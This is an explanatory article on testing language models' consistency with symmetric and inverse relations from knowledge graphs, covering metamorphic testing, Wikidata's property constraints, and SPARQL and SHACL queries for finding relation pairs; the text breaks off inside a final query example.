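# Symmetric and inverse relations in knowledge graphs as tests of whether language models answer consistently

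## Triples, symmetric and inverse relations, and why equivalent facts make a test

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network of nodes, which represent things such as people, towns and companies, joined by labelled links, which represent relations such as *sibling* or *capital of*. Some relations always hold in both directions. For example, if Diego is Raul's sibling, then Raul is Diego's. Others come in matched pairs, so that if a region contains a town, the town is part of the region. In both cases, the same fact can be worded in two directions. Researchers who study large language models (the systems behind chatbots) give a model both wordings and compare its answers. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, its answers contradict each other, and researchers can see this without looking up the fact.

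### Knowledge graphs and triples

People have used the phrase "knowledge graph" since at least 1972, and it became common after Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012, but it still has no agreed definition. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, define it broadly as a graph of data intended to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, with entities as nodes and relations between them as edges. Many companies keep such graphs for search or advertising. Others are open to anyone, including Wikidata, one of the best known. Volunteers edit it, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, hosts it. Wikidata held more than 123 million entries in October 2026.

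The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026), an introduction to the web's standard format for graph data, gives "Bob is a friend of Alice" as an example. The formal specification, W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), defines a graph as a set of triples.

Every triple has a direction, from subject to object. The primer's example graph has a triple for Bob's friendship with Alice but none for Alice's friendship with Bob, and nothing in the bare format implies the second. Even a link that runs both ways requires two triples. When Hogan and colleagues draw a bus route between two Chilean cities as a double-headed arrow, they note that it stands for two directed edges.

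In 2019, Petroni and colleagues began testing language models on facts from such graphs. The usual method uses a sentence template for each relation, such as "X is the capital of Y". The tester inserts the subject, blanks out the object, and has the model complete the sentence, as in "Paris is the capital of ___". Kassner (2025) also uses this method for older models in *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models*. With newer models, the tester can simply ask a question. Most of this work scored each fact by itself. Kassner objects that a good score on isolated facts leaves it unclear whether or how an answer relates to the other statements it implies.

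### Symmetric and inverse relations

Write *r*(*s*, *o*) for the triple with subject *s*, relation *r* and object *o*. A relation *r* is symmetric if, for every *s* and *o*,

*r*(*s*, *o*) if and only if *r*(*o*, *s*).

*Sibling*, *spouse* and *shares a border with* are symmetric. A relation *r*′ is the inverse of *r* (logicians also say the converse) if, for every *s* and *o*,

*r*(*s*, *o*) if and only if *r*′(*o*, *s*).

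*Contains* and *part of* are inverses, and so are *employs* and *employed by*. A symmetric relation is its own inverse, so the definition of inverse relations also covers symmetric ones. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a single definition for both, under which two triples are equivalent facts if swapping the subject and object of one and replacing its relation with the inverse gives the other. Equivalent facts are either both true or both false.

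Two relations are inverses only if each implies the other when the entities are exchanged. If A is the father of B, then B is a child of A. But *child of* is not the inverse of *father of*, because B is also a child of B's mother. A model that accepts "Ben is a child of Ann" and rejects "Ann is the father of Ben" has made no mistake. This problem does not arise with symmetric relations. If "A is related to B" implies "B is related to A" for every pair of entities, then applying the same rule to B and A gives the reverse implication.

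Many relations are not symmetric, and these are of two kinds. An asymmetric relation rules out its own reversal. If Ann is a parent of Ben, Ben cannot be a parent of Ann. A merely one-way relation leaves the reversal open. If Ann admires Ben, Ben may or may not admire Ann. A tester who treated *admires* as symmetric would mark correct answers as contradictions.

Both sorts of relation can still be used for testing because both have inverses. "Ann is a parent of Ben" pairs with "Ben is a child of Ann", and "Ann admires Ben" with "Ben has Ann as an admirer". An asymmetric relation can also be tested by swapping the names and keeping the relation the same. A model that accepts both "Ann is a parent of Ben" and "Ben is a parent of Ann" must be wrong about at least one of them. It can consistently reject both, since Ann and Ben may be unrelated.

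### The Maradona siblings

He and colleagues give an example from their tests of OLMo2-13B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The triple is (Diego Maradona, sibling, Raul Maradona). Diego was one of the most famous footballers in history, and Raul is much less well known. In one form of the test, the model must answer the question "Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named Raul Maradona?" with only "Yes" or "No". In a second form, it must label a statement of the fact "True" or "False". The model accepted the fact when Diego was the subject but rejected it when Raul was.

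Ignorance does not easily explain this result, because a model that lacked the fact would probably fail in both directions unless it was guessing. An ordinary quiz would have missed the problem, since it would have asked the question in only one direction, and the model's mark would have depended on which brother was named first. The example resembles the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot infer "B is A".

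### Why the test needs no answer key

Someone who knows nothing about the Maradona family can still tell that OLMo2-13B made an error. The forward triple (as the graph records it) and the backward triple (with the two names exchanged) have the same truth value, but the model answered yes to one and no to the other, so exactly one answer is wrong. The two men are brothers, so the wrong answer is the no. If the graph had been mistaken and the men were unrelated, the yes would have been wrong instead, and the error count would have been the same. This is useful when the facts come from a database that volunteers edit, since some of them may be wrong.

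Agreement between the two answers proves much less. The table gives the four possible outcomes for a pair of equivalent facts.

| Forward answer | Backward answer | Consistent? | If the fact is true | If the fact is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Both right | Both wrong |
| No | No | Yes | Both wrong | Both right |
| Yes | No | No | Only forward right | Only backward right |
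| No | Yes | No | Only backward right | Only forward right |

The last two rows are discordant pairs, so exactly one answer in each is wrong, whatever the facts are. In each of the first two rows, either both answers are right or both are wrong, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. A model that replied "Yes" to every question would be consistent, but its answers wouldn't help anyone tell true statements from false ones.

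Suppose a tester gives a model 100 pairs and finds that 20 are discordant. Each discordant pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so these pairs account for 20 wrong answers out of 200. The other 80 pairs could contain between 0 and 160 more, so the model's accuracy lies between 10% and 90%. In general, if *d* is the share of discordant pairs, accuracy lies between *d*/2 and 1 − *d*/2. The upper limit is the informative one, because it falls as inconsistency rises, whereas even a perfectly consistent model could get every answer wrong.

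Kassner gives an example of answers that are consistent but wrong. A model may output that birds have wings, that a poodle is a bird, and therefore that poodles have wings. Attempts to improve models can also affect consistency and accuracy differently. When Kassner and her co-workers trained models to answer paraphrased questions alike, consistency rose by 5.8 percentage points and accuracy by only 1.8. Their later system, which looks for contradictions among a model's statements and repairs them, raised consistency by 8 to 11 points without harming overall accuracy. A better consistency score may therefore come with more correct answers, but it doesn't guarantee them.

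The logic assumes a forced choice. If the model may also answer "unknown", a "yes" in one direction and an "unknown" in the other is odd but not strictly a contradiction. "Accepts" means only that the model answered yes. Kassner uses a model's "beliefs" in much the same limited sense, and warns readers not to take the human word too literally.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers faced the problem of missing answer keys long before language models existed. They use the word "oracle" for any means of telling whether a program's output is right. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a method for testing programs that have no practical oracle. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from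 x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the end points, run the program again and compare the two distances.

Chen and colleagues tried this on a program with a deliberate bug, which reported a distance of 34 between two points in a small network. The swapped query, together with queries for two stretches of the route, exposed the bug. They also note that the swap doesn't work as a test on a network of one-way links, where the two distances can correctly differ. Similarly, *admires*, unlike *sibling*, need not hold in both directions.

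A metamorphic relation is a rule of this kind, one that connects the outputs for two or more related inputs. (The word "relation" here has nothing to do with the relations in a knowledge graph.) A simpler case, from Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, is that a number and its negative must have the same square. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the rule as an implication:

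if *R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂), then *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

Here *f* is the system under test, *x*₁ is the original input, and *x*₂ is the follow-up input the tester derives from it. For the Maradona pair, *x*₁ is the forward question and *x*₂ is the backward one. *R*ᵢ is the condition that the two questions concern equivalent facts, and *R*ₒ is the condition that the answers match.

A correct system must satisfy the rule, so a violation reveals a fault even when nobody has checked either output, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stress in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies. *LGMT* (2026) applies the same principle to logic problems. If a model judges an argument valid and a logically related version of it invalid, its reasoning has failed somewhere. The method is attractive largely because it saves work. Terragni points out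 that a tester writes the rule once and can then apply it to any number of inputs. A tester who has established that *sibling* is symmetric can turn every sibling triple in a graph into a test pair without hand labelling.

Cho and colleagues measured how much a test like this misses by running about 560,000 metamorphic tests on data that had an answer key. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all old by now, and most of the rules concerned misspellings, paraphrases and the like. In about 53% of tests, the rule held and the answer to the original input was correct. In 27%, the rule held but that answer was wrong. The rule failed in the remaining fifth or so, which split almost evenly between correct and incorrect original answers. So the original answer was wrong in about a third of the tests that passed, and the rules caught only a little over a quarter of the wrong original answers.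 They suggest that a model that misreads the first input tends to misread the second in the same way. These proportions will not carry over to sibling facts in a 2026 model, but they show that passing such a test can be weak evidence that an answer is correct.

Metamorphic tests also raise false alarms. Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 violations by hand and found that about 62% were genuine faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that altered its meaning, as when an automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". The other main cause was the difficulty of judging whether two free-form answers meant the same thing. One of their rules is similar to the tests described here. Under this rule, if two entities in an asymmetric relation are swapped, the model should name the opposite relation. It had the highest failure rate of the 36 rules they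 ran, 80%, but the scoring may account for some of the failures. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", and their software could count a switch between these two correct labels as a failure.

A language model can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Cho and colleagues reran every failed test nine more times. Of these tests, 62% failed on more than half of the ten runs, but only 28% failed on all ten. A single pair of conflicting answers may therefore be due to chance, and a tester needs many pairs or repeated runs to attribute the conflict to the direction of the question.

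Equivalent facts avoid some of these troubles. If the model may answer only "Yes" or "No", comparing its answers takes no judgement. Cho and colleagues had no comparison problems in the one task where the model chose from three fixed labels. The rule that equivalent facts should get the same answer is also more reliable than most rules in language testing. Symmetry is part of what "sibling" means, whereas swapping in a synonym only roughly preserves the sentiment of a film review ("superb" may be stronger than "great"). The remaining risk is that the graph labels a relation symmetric when it is not, or that the sentence with the names exchanged does not say quite the same thing as the original.

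## How knowledge graphs record symmetry and inverses

A tester who wants pairs of equivalent facts must first know which relations are symmetric and which have inverses. Builders of knowledge graphs usually attach this information to the relations themselves, as axioms or constraints. An axiom is a statement that software can draw conclusions from. If a graph has an axiom that *spouse* is symmetric but records a marriage for only one partner, software can add the matching fact for the other. A constraint is a rule for checking data, and it only lets software report that the matching fact is missing. Wikidata uses constraints, and their exact form determines whether a pair of facts is equivalent.

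### Axioms in OWL

OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is the web's standard language for describing the vocabulary of a graph in logical terms. It takes one line to declare a symmetric relation and one line to declare a pair of inverses (the word "a" in the first line is short for "is a"):

```
:spouse    a              owl:SymmetricProperty .
:contains  owl:inverseOf  :partOf .
```

A program called a reasoner then applies these axioms to the data. Given (Ann, spouse, Ben), it derives (Ben, spouse, Ann). Given (Bavaria, contains, Munich), it derives (Munich, part of, Bavaria), and it can also derive the first fact from the second because *inverseOf* works in both directions.

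In OWL, a fact missing from the graph may still be true, so a marriage recorded on only one spouse's entry is treated as incomplete, not as an error. If an editor records the wrong husband for Ann, the reasoner adds a second false fact to match the first. This doesn't harm a consistency test, which only requires that the two facts are both true or both false.

### Why Wikidata only reports what is missing

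Some Wikidata properties resemble OWL terms, but Wikidata does not commit to OWL's logic. Its community concentrates on the data and lets the vocabulary grow alongside, as Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues explain in *Formalizing and Validating Wikidata's Property Constraints using SHACL and SPARQL*. Wikidata relies on property constraints to keep usage consistent. The first constraint dates from 2015, according to *Formalizing Property Constraints in Wikidata* (Ferranti, Polleres and colleagues, 2022). By early 2023 there were 32 constraint types, and about 99% of properties had at least one constraint. The symmetric constraint applied to 48 properties and the inverse constraint to 125.

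When an editor enters a value that breaks a constraint, Wikidata saves the value and shows a warning, according to a task description on Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia's site for tracking bugs and requests. The constraint does not add the missing statement, so someone must add it by hand or decide that the anomaly is acceptable.

Wikidata lists *spouse* as its own inverse and also gives it a symmetric constraint. Either declaration should let a user find someone's spouse by looking at that person's entry. However, *Wikidata on MARS* (Patel-Schneider and Martin, 2020) reports that in June 2020 Wikidata held more than 3,800 spouse statements recorded on only one spouse's entry, for subjects ranging from Roman gods to politicians, so a careful user has to search in both directions.

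Volunteers have asked for software that fills in the inverses automatically, but this would be impractical for many relations. In 2020, Wikidata had entries for over 7.9 million humans, each with a statement that the person is an *instance of* human. The entry for "human" would have needed as many statements pointing back. According to a comment on Wikimedia Phabricator, a proposal for automatic inverses was in the top ten of a 2018 community survey until two editors pointed out that adding them all would be unworkable.

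### The encoding of a symmetric property

Wikidata gives each property a P-number and each item, such as a person, a place or a type of constraint, a Q-number. To declare that *spouse* (P26) is symmetric, an editor adds a statement to that property's entry, just as they might add a date of birth to a person's entry. The statement uses the property *property constraint* (P2302) and has the value "symmetric constraint" (Q21510862).

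In Wikidata's graph format, that statement takes two triples:

```
wd:P26   p:P2302    wds:X .
wds:X    ps:P2302   wd:Q21510862 .
```

Here wds:X stands for the long identifier that Wikidata generates for the statement, which has its own node in the graph. A plain triple cannot hold details such as the date when a marriage began, so Wikidata attaches these to the statement node and calls them qualifiers. The prefix "wd:" marks an entity, "p:" leads from an entity to a statement about it, "ps:" leads from the statement to its value, and "pq:" leads from the statement to a qualifier. Ordinary facts also have a shortcut, "wdt:", which links the subject directly to the object.

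An inverse constraint needs one more piece of information, the name of the partner property. The editor supplies it with the qualifier *property* (P2306). The usage note in WikiDP's *inverse constraint*, a copy of the Wikidata entry, gives *mother* (P25) and *child* (P40) as its example in the Ukrainian version. Written out, a constraint on *mother* that points to *child* looks like this:

```
wd:P25   p:P2302    wds:Y .
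wds:Y    ps:P2302   wd:Q21510855 ;
         pq:P2306   wd:P40 .
```

Q21510855 is "inverse constraint". The declaration belongs to *mother* alone. Nothing in it adds a matching constraint to *child*.

Editors can use the qualifier *constraint status* (P2316) to mark a constraint as mandatory or as a suggestion. A constraint with no status counts as normal. Another qualifier, *exception to constraint* (P2303), lists entries that may break the rule. For example, the Canary Islands have two co-capitals, so editors list them as an exception to the rule that a place has one capital.

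In practice, these markings are an uncertain guide. Martin and Patel-Schneider (2020), in *Wikidata Constraints on MARS*, cite a count in which 29.2% of constraints were mandatory and only 4.6% listed any exceptions. Wikidata's help page called constraints "hints, not firm restrictions", while a community report set a goal of no exceptions for 21 types. Ferranti and colleagues found that Wikidata's violation reports did not distinguish constraints by status and included ones that editors had deprecated. A mandatory status shows that editors want the data to follow the pattern, but it does not prove that the relation is symmetric.

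Wikidata also records symmetry and inverses outside the constraint system. *Inverse property* (P1696) links one property directly to another that "relates the subject and object in reverse order", according to *inverse property (P1696)*, CityGraph's copy of the entry. The idea comes from OWL. Rhizome, a digital art organisation, has an equivalent property in its own database, *inverse of (P5)*, which cites OWL's definition of *inverseOf*. In Wikidata, however, no reasoner acts on the link. *Inverse label item* (P7087) points to an item whose label names the reverse reading of a property, which is useful when no partner property exists.

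Editors used to mark a property as symmetric by classifying it as an instance of "symmetric property" (Q18647518). WikiDP's *symmetric property (Q18647518)* describes this class as equivalent to OWL's *SymmetricProperty*, but adds that editors should now use the symmetric constraint instead. A tester who searches only for members of the old class may therefore miss symmetric properties. For asymmetric relations, which cannot hold in both directions, Wikidata had a class but no constraint in 2020, as Martin and Patel-Schneider noted, so a tester looking for them had to rely on the class.

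| Identifier | Wikidata's label | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P2302 | property constraint | Attaches a constraint to a property |
| Q21510862 | symmetric constraint | Value of P2302 for symmetric properties |
| Q21510855 | inverse constraint | Value of P2302 for properties with an inverse |
| P2306 | property | Qualifier that gives the partner property |
| P2316 | constraint status | Qualifier for mandatory or suggested constraints |
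| P2303 | exception to constraint | Qualifier that lists permitted exceptions |
| P1696 | inverse property | Direct link between two properties |
| P7087 | inverse label item | Link to a name for the reverse reading |
| Q18647518 | symmetric property | Old class, now deprecated |

### What the constraints mean in logic

The triples in this encoding attach the label "symmetric constraint" to *spouse* but don't define symmetry, so a person must read a help page to learn what the label requires. Martin and Patel-Schneider's main complaint is that Wikidata states the meaning of its constraints only in natural language, which leaves each programmer who builds a checker to interpret the prose. Ferranti and colleagues had the same problem. They found help pages for 28 of the 32 constraint types and had to settle some ambiguities by experiment because the code behind Wikidata's violation reports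 was not public.

Martin and Patel-Schneider give the missing definitions as logical formulas. For *spouse* alone the formula is short:

spouse(*x*, *y*) → spouse(*y*, *x*).

The arrow means "implies", and the formula must hold for every choice of *x* and *y*. The general version covers any relation *r* that has the constraint:

property_constraint(*r*, symmetric_constraint) ∧ *r*(*x*, *y*) → *r*(*y*, *x*).

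The sign ∧ means "and". The formula for inverses also has to find the partner property among the qualifiers. If *CQ* is the set of qualifiers on the constraint statement, then

property_constraint(*r*₁, inverse_constraint)@*CQ* ∧ (property : *r*₂) ∈ *CQ* ∧ *r*₁(*s*, *o*) → *r*₂(*o*, *s*).

If *r*₁ has an inverse constraint whose qualifier gives *r*₂ as the partner, then every fact *r*₁(*s*, *o*) requires the fact *r*₂(*o*, *s*). Both formulas are one-way implications.

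The same formula can serve as a rule or as a constraint. Used as a rule, it adds *r*(*y*, *x*) wherever it finds *r*(*x*, *y*). To use it as a constraint, a checker looks for cases that make it false, namely those where

*r*(*x*, *y*) ∧ ¬*r*(*y*, *x*).

Here ¬ means "not in the data". Each match is a constraint violation. Martin and Patel-Schneider would run the rules before checking the constraints, so that the checker doesn't report facts as missing when they follow from others already in the graph.

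Some researchers favour treating symmetry as a rule because they see it as part of the definition of *spouse* or *sibling*, and a definition has no exceptions. They suspect that Wikidata treats symmetry as a constraint partly for lack of an effective way to represent rules. For testing, the argument from definition matters more than the status editors have assigned. If symmetry is part of a relation's meaning, a missing reverse statement is a gap in the data, and the two facts are still equivalent.

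Not every qualifier on a statement also holds for its reverse. A marriage has the same start date whichever spouse is named first, and Martin and Patel-Schneider quote a formula that copies the start date, end date and place to the reverse statement. They also show how to require identical qualifiers on both statements, but warn that this may not be desirable. For example, Ben may be Ann's first husband while Ann is Ben's second wife. If a tester includes "first" in a question and only swaps the names to make the reverse question, the two questions won't be equivalent.

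Some symmetric facts exist only in qualifiers, so a tester who collects only plain triples would miss them. In the Wikimedia Phabricator task *Check "symmetric" and "inverse" constraints on qualifiers and references*, which was still open, a developer discusses the qualifier *together with* (P1706). If one person received an award together with another, the second should also have received it together with the first.

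### The same checks in SPARQL and SHACL

Two standard languages can express these formulas in a form that a computer can run. SPARQL, the query language for graph data, describes a violation and retrieves every match. The following query finds one-sided marriages:

```
SELECT ?x ?y WHERE {
  ?x wdt:P26 ?y .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?y wdt:P26 ?x }
}
```

The names with question marks are variables. The first condition matches any *x* with a spouse *y*, and the filter keeps only cases where *y* has no spouse statement pointing back to *x*. The query directly translates *r*(*x*, *y*) ∧ ¬*r*(*y*, *x*). TU Dresden (2025) sets a query for this purpose as an exercise in its knowledge graph course. Replacing the first P26 with P25 and the second with P40 gives a query that checks *mother* against *child*.

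SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, became a web standard in 2017. Its users describe what correct data look like, and a program called a validator reports whatever doesn't fit. The description is known as a shape. One possible shape for *spouse* is:

```
:SpouseShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetSubjectsOf wdt:P26 ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path [ sh:inversePath wdt:P26 ] ;
    sh:equals wdt:P26
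  ] .
```

The second line selects everyone who has a spouse statement. The rest requires that, for each person selected, the set of people who list that person as a spouse equals the set of people that person lists. DASH, a vocabulary that extends SHACL, also has a ready-made symmetry check. Zazuko's *Symmetric constraint component* gives the check's rule as "if A relates to B then B must relate to A".

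An equality test of this kind suits symmetric relations but is too strict for *mother* and *child*. Suppose Ben's entry lists Ann as his mother, and the entries for Ann and Carl both list Ben as a child. The set of people whose entries list Ben as a child contains Ann and Carl, while the set of his mothers contains only Ann. The two sets differ, so the validator would report an error in correct data.

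Ferranti and colleagues translated all 32 Wikidata constraint types into SPARQL. They could express 26 of them fully in the core of SHACL, including the symmetric and inverse constraints. They prefer SPARQL for Wikidata because one query can cover every property that has a given constraint, whereas their SHACL method needs a separate shape for each property. They also knew of no SHACL validator that could handle a graph of Wikidata's size. However, Wikidata's public query service stops any SPARQL query after 60 seconds.

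Their work also revealed a problem with the "wdt:" shortcut. Wikidata's editors can rank statements as preferred, normal or deprecated. If a property has a preferred value in an entry, the shortcut returns only that value. Suppose an editor marks a man's second marriage as preferred. The shortcut still leads from his first wife's entry to him, but no longer from his entry to her. The query above would list the first marriage as one-sided even though both statements exist. Replacing "wdt:P26" with the longer path "p:P26/ps:P26" fixes this by going through the statement nodes, but it also includes deprecated statements. When Ferranti and colleagues compared their results for other constraints with Wikidata's own reports, ranks were a common cause of the mismatches.

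### When a declaration yields equivalent facts

Two facts are equivalent only if each implies the other, but each formula above gives an implication in only one direction. For a symmetric relation, that is enough because the formula holds for all pairs. Substituting *a* for *x* and *b* for *y* gives *r*(*a*, *b*) → *r*(*b*, *a*), and swapping the two entities gives *r*(*b*, *a*) → *r*(*a*, *b*).

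The proof depends on the words "for all", because the second step may fail for any pair that is an exception. Wikidata's label doesn't rule out exceptions, so a tester must judge from the relation's meaning whether there are any.

The same argument doesn't work for a single inverse constraint. Suppose that for all *s* and *o*,

*r*₁(*s*, *o*) → *r*₂(*o*, *s*).

Swapping the entities in *r*₁(*s*, *o*) → *r*₂(*o*, *s*) gives *r*₁(*o*, *s*) → *r*₂(*s*, *o*), which is still an implication from *r*₁ to *r*₂. No substitution of entities gives an implication from *r*₂ to *r*₁.

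*Mother* and *child* provide a counterexample. Wikidata's *mother* runs from a person to that person's female parent, as CityGraph's *mother (P25)*, another copied entry, makes clear. *Child* runs from a parent to a child. Consider a family with three facts:

- mother(Ben, Ann)
- child(Ann, Ben)
- child(Carl, Ben)

The inverse constraint on *mother* holds here because the only *mother* fact is mother(Ben, Ann), and the fact it requires, child(Ann, Ben), is present. But child(Carl, Ben) is also true, while mother(Ben, Carl) is false because Carl is Ben's father. So a *mother* fact implies a *child* fact with the names swapped, but swapping the names in a *child* fact may give either a *mother* or a *father* fact.

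Wikidata's alternative names for the properties reflect this. CityGraph's *child (P40)* has both "father of" and "mother of" as alternative names, while *mother* has "child of" and "parent". These names help people find a property in a search box, but someone who used them to write test questions could easily turn a statement about a mother into one that is equally true of a father.

The Wikimedia Phabricator request *Create condition for properties to declare inverse relationship properties* proposes that when X has the child Y, the software should automatically add that Y has the mother X. If the software applied this rule to every parent, it would wrongly record fathers as mothers. An OWL reasoner would make the same mistake if somebody declared *mother* and *child* to be inverses using *inverseOf*.

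Inverse constraints give an equivalence only if each property lists the other as its inverse. The constraint on *r*₁ then gives *r*₁(*s*, *o*) → *r*₂(*o*, *s*), and the constraint on *r*₂ gives *r*₂(*o*, *s*) → *r*₁(*s*, *o*). But mutual constraints show only that editors regard the two properties as exact inverses. If an editor gave *child* an inverse constraint pointing to *mother*, the constraints on the two properties would match, but one of them would be wrong.

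Listing both *mother* and *father* as partners of *child* wouldn't help either. Under Martin and Patel-Schneider's formula, every listed partner must hold, so each parent would have to be both. The correct statement has an "or" in it:

child(*x*, *y*) → mother(*y*, *x*) ∨ father(*y*, *x*).

A tester can still use the pair if the question makes clear that the parent is female. When *x* is a woman, "*x* is *y*'s mother" and "*y* is *x*'s child" are equivalent.

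A one-way implication can also test consistency, but only in one direction. A model that accepts "Ben's mother is Ann" and rejects "Ann has a child named Ben" has contradicted itself. However, a model can correctly accept the *child* statement and reject the *mother* statement, as in Carl's case. The table shows which mixed answers are contradictions, with the forward fact written as *r*(*s*, *o*) or *r*₁(*s*, *o*).

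| What holds for all pairs | Forward yes, backward no | Forward no, backward yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric constraint on *r* | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Inverse constraint on *r*₁ only | Contradiction | No contradiction |
| Inverse constraints on both *r*₁ and *r*₂ | Contradiction | Contradiction |

A tester who treated every inverse constraint as an equivalence would count some correct answers as errors. These miscounts would all be in the same direction, so they could look like a directional bias in the model.

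### The view that inverses are an artefact

Some designers think that inverse properties shouldn't exist as separate things. This is the position of CIDOC CRM, an ontology that museums and archives use to describe cultural heritage. On its mailing list, Eleni Tsouloucha pointed out that two properties about time had no inverse forms, and argued that they should (Tsouloucha and Doerr, 2024). Martin Doerr replied that inverse properties are "an artefact of RDF encoding", RDF being the web's standard format for triples. He argued that in first-order logic every property can be read in both directions. For him, the only question is whether a label for the reverse reading would be a useful starting point in a graph or a query.

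The ontology's notation follows this view by adding an "i" to a property's number to form its inverse, so P81i(*x*, *y*) means exactly P81(*y*, *x*). (These numbers are unrelated to Wikidata's.) Many of its properties have one number and two names, such as "consists of (forms part of)". A symmetric property needs only one name because it reads the same both ways. A discussion of the naming rules on the CIDOC CRM site gives "borders with" as an example. Semantic MediaWiki's *Inverse Properties* describes a simpler notation for data on wikis, in which a minus sign before a property's name reverses it. For example, "-parent of" means "child of", so users don't need to create a second property.

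On this view, *mother* and *child* no longer pose a problem. The inverse of "has the mother" is "is the mother of", and *child* is a different relation that overlaps with it. A fact and its reverse reading are one fact, so the data can't contain one without the other and needs no constraint to keep them consistent.

The drawback is that a person who looks at one entry may not see the facts stored on another. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add WhatLinksHere (inverse properties) section to the Wikidata item pages* describes this problem on Wikidata, where an entry does not show that others link to it, and calls the one-way links a "fundamental system defect". Its proposed remedy is consistent with Doerr's view, because it would display the incoming links without storing them a second time.

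A tester can use the same idea to reverse almost any relation. For example, "Ben's mother is Ann" and "Ann is the mother of Ben" are equivalent regardless of what Wikidata's editors have declared. But such a pair keeps the same key word and may differ little more than two paraphrases do. Switching from *contains* to *part of* also tests whether the model connects two different relation words, but the tester has to establish that the two relations are exact inverses.

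## Querying the constraints to find candidate relations

Wikidata stores constraints as statements on the entries for properties, so a tester can search them like any other data. One SPARQL query lists the symmetric properties, and another lists the pairs of inverses. Both run on the Wikidata Query Service, a website where anyone can enter a query and download the results. The results are only candidates, because some relations have too few facts for a test and others concern Wikidata's own maintenance.

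### Listing the symmetric properties

This query returns every property with a symmetric constraint:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?property ?name ?status WHERE {
  ?property p:P2302 ?statement .
  ?statement ps:P2302 wd:Q21510862 .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?statement wikibase:rank wikibase:DeprecatedRank }
  OPTIONAL { ?statement pq:P2316 ?status }
  OPTIONAL { ?property rdfs:label ?name . FILTER (LANG(?name) = "en") }
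}
```

The first line makes the property, its English name and the status of its constraint the columns of the results table. DISTINCT removes duplicate rows. The second line matches every property that has a constraint of any kind and uses ?statement for the node where Wikidata keeps the constraint's details. The third line keeps only the statements whose value is Q21510862, the symmetric constraint. The fourth discards those that editors have deprecated.

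The last two conditions fetch the constraint status and the English name. The status condition needs OPTIONAL because a constraint with normal status has no status qualifier. Without OPTIONAL, the query would return only the few properties marked as mandatory or suggested.

The query service predefines the prefixes, but a tester who uses other software must declare them at the top of the query. Ferranti and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a tester can list the properties with another type of constraint by changing only the constraint's identifier.

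A shorter query seems to do the same job:

```
SELECT ?property WHERE { ?property wdt:P2302 wd:Q21510862 }
```

This short query uses the "wdt:" shortcut. It leaves out deprecated constraints, because Wikidata creates no shortcut for them. But the shortcut bypasses the statement node, so the query can't retrieve qualifiers such as the status or the list of exceptions. This is a bigger problem for inverse constraints, because the partner property is itself a qualifier. The query could find that *mother* has an inverse constraint but not that the constraint points to *child*.

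Ranks can also make the short query's results incomplete, as they did with marriages. All of a property's constraints are values of P2302, so if an editor ranked another constraint as preferred, the symmetric constraint would be missing from the results.

### Listing pairs that name each other

An inverse constraint on one property gives an implication in only one direction, so the second query keeps a pair only if each property names the other:

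```
SELECT DISTINCT ?p1 ?name1 ?p2 ?name2 WHERE {
  ?p1 p:P2302 ?s1 .
  ?s1 ps:P2302 wd:Q21510855 ;
      pq:P2306 ?p2 .
  ?p2 p:P2302 ?s2 .
  ?s2 ps:P2302 wd:Q21510855 ;
      pq:P2306 ?p1 .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?s1 wikibase:rank wikibase:DeprecatedRank }
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?s2 wikibase:rank wikibase:DeprecatedRank }
  FILTER (STR(?p1) < STR(?p2))
  OPTIONAL { ?p1 rdfs:label ?name1 . FILTER (LANG(?name1) = "en") }
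  OPTIONAL { ?p2 rdfs:label ?name2 . FILTER (LANG(?name2) = "en") }
}
```

After the line that names the columns, the next three lines find a property ?p1 with an inverse constraint and read its partner ?p2 from the qualifier P2306. (A semicolon means that the next line has the same subject.) The three lines after that start from ?p2 and require an inverse constraint whose qualifier leads back to ?p1. They remove a pair if, for example, *mother* lists *child* as its inverse but *child* doesn't list *mother*. A tester who also wants one-way declarations can delete the second three lines and the two filters that depend on them, the one that contains ?s2 and the one that compares ?p1 with ?p2.

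The two rank filters discard deprecated constraints on either side. The comparison of ?p1 with ?p2 treats the identifiers as text and keeps only the row in which the first comes earlier. Otherwise, every pair would appear twice, once in each order. It also removes any property listed as its own inverse, but replacing "<" with "<=" keeps such properties. The last two conditions fetch the names.

The query must take the constraint type and the partner from the same node, because other types of constraint also use P2306. For example, Ferranti and colleagues describe a constraint on *FIFA player ID* that uses P2306 to name *occupation*, a property that anyone with such an ID must also have. A query that took the type and the partner from different nodes could match a property with an unrelated "inverse".

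### Deprecated constraints and constraint status

The rank filters miss a few constraints that editors meant to retire. When editors deprecate a constraint, they can record why with the qualifier *reason for deprecated rank* (P2241). Ferranti and colleagues found five constraints that had this qualifier but not the deprecated rank to go with it. A cautious tester can exclude them with one more line:

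```
FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?statement pq:P2241 ?reason }
```

The second query needs the same line twice, once for ?s1 and once for ?s2. In February 2023, inverse constraints used the qualifier but symmetric ones did not, so the omission probably does more harm in the second query.

To keep only mandatory constraints, a tester adds the first of these lines to the first query. To keep everything except suggestions, they add the second instead:

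```
?statement pq:P2316 wd:Q21502408 .
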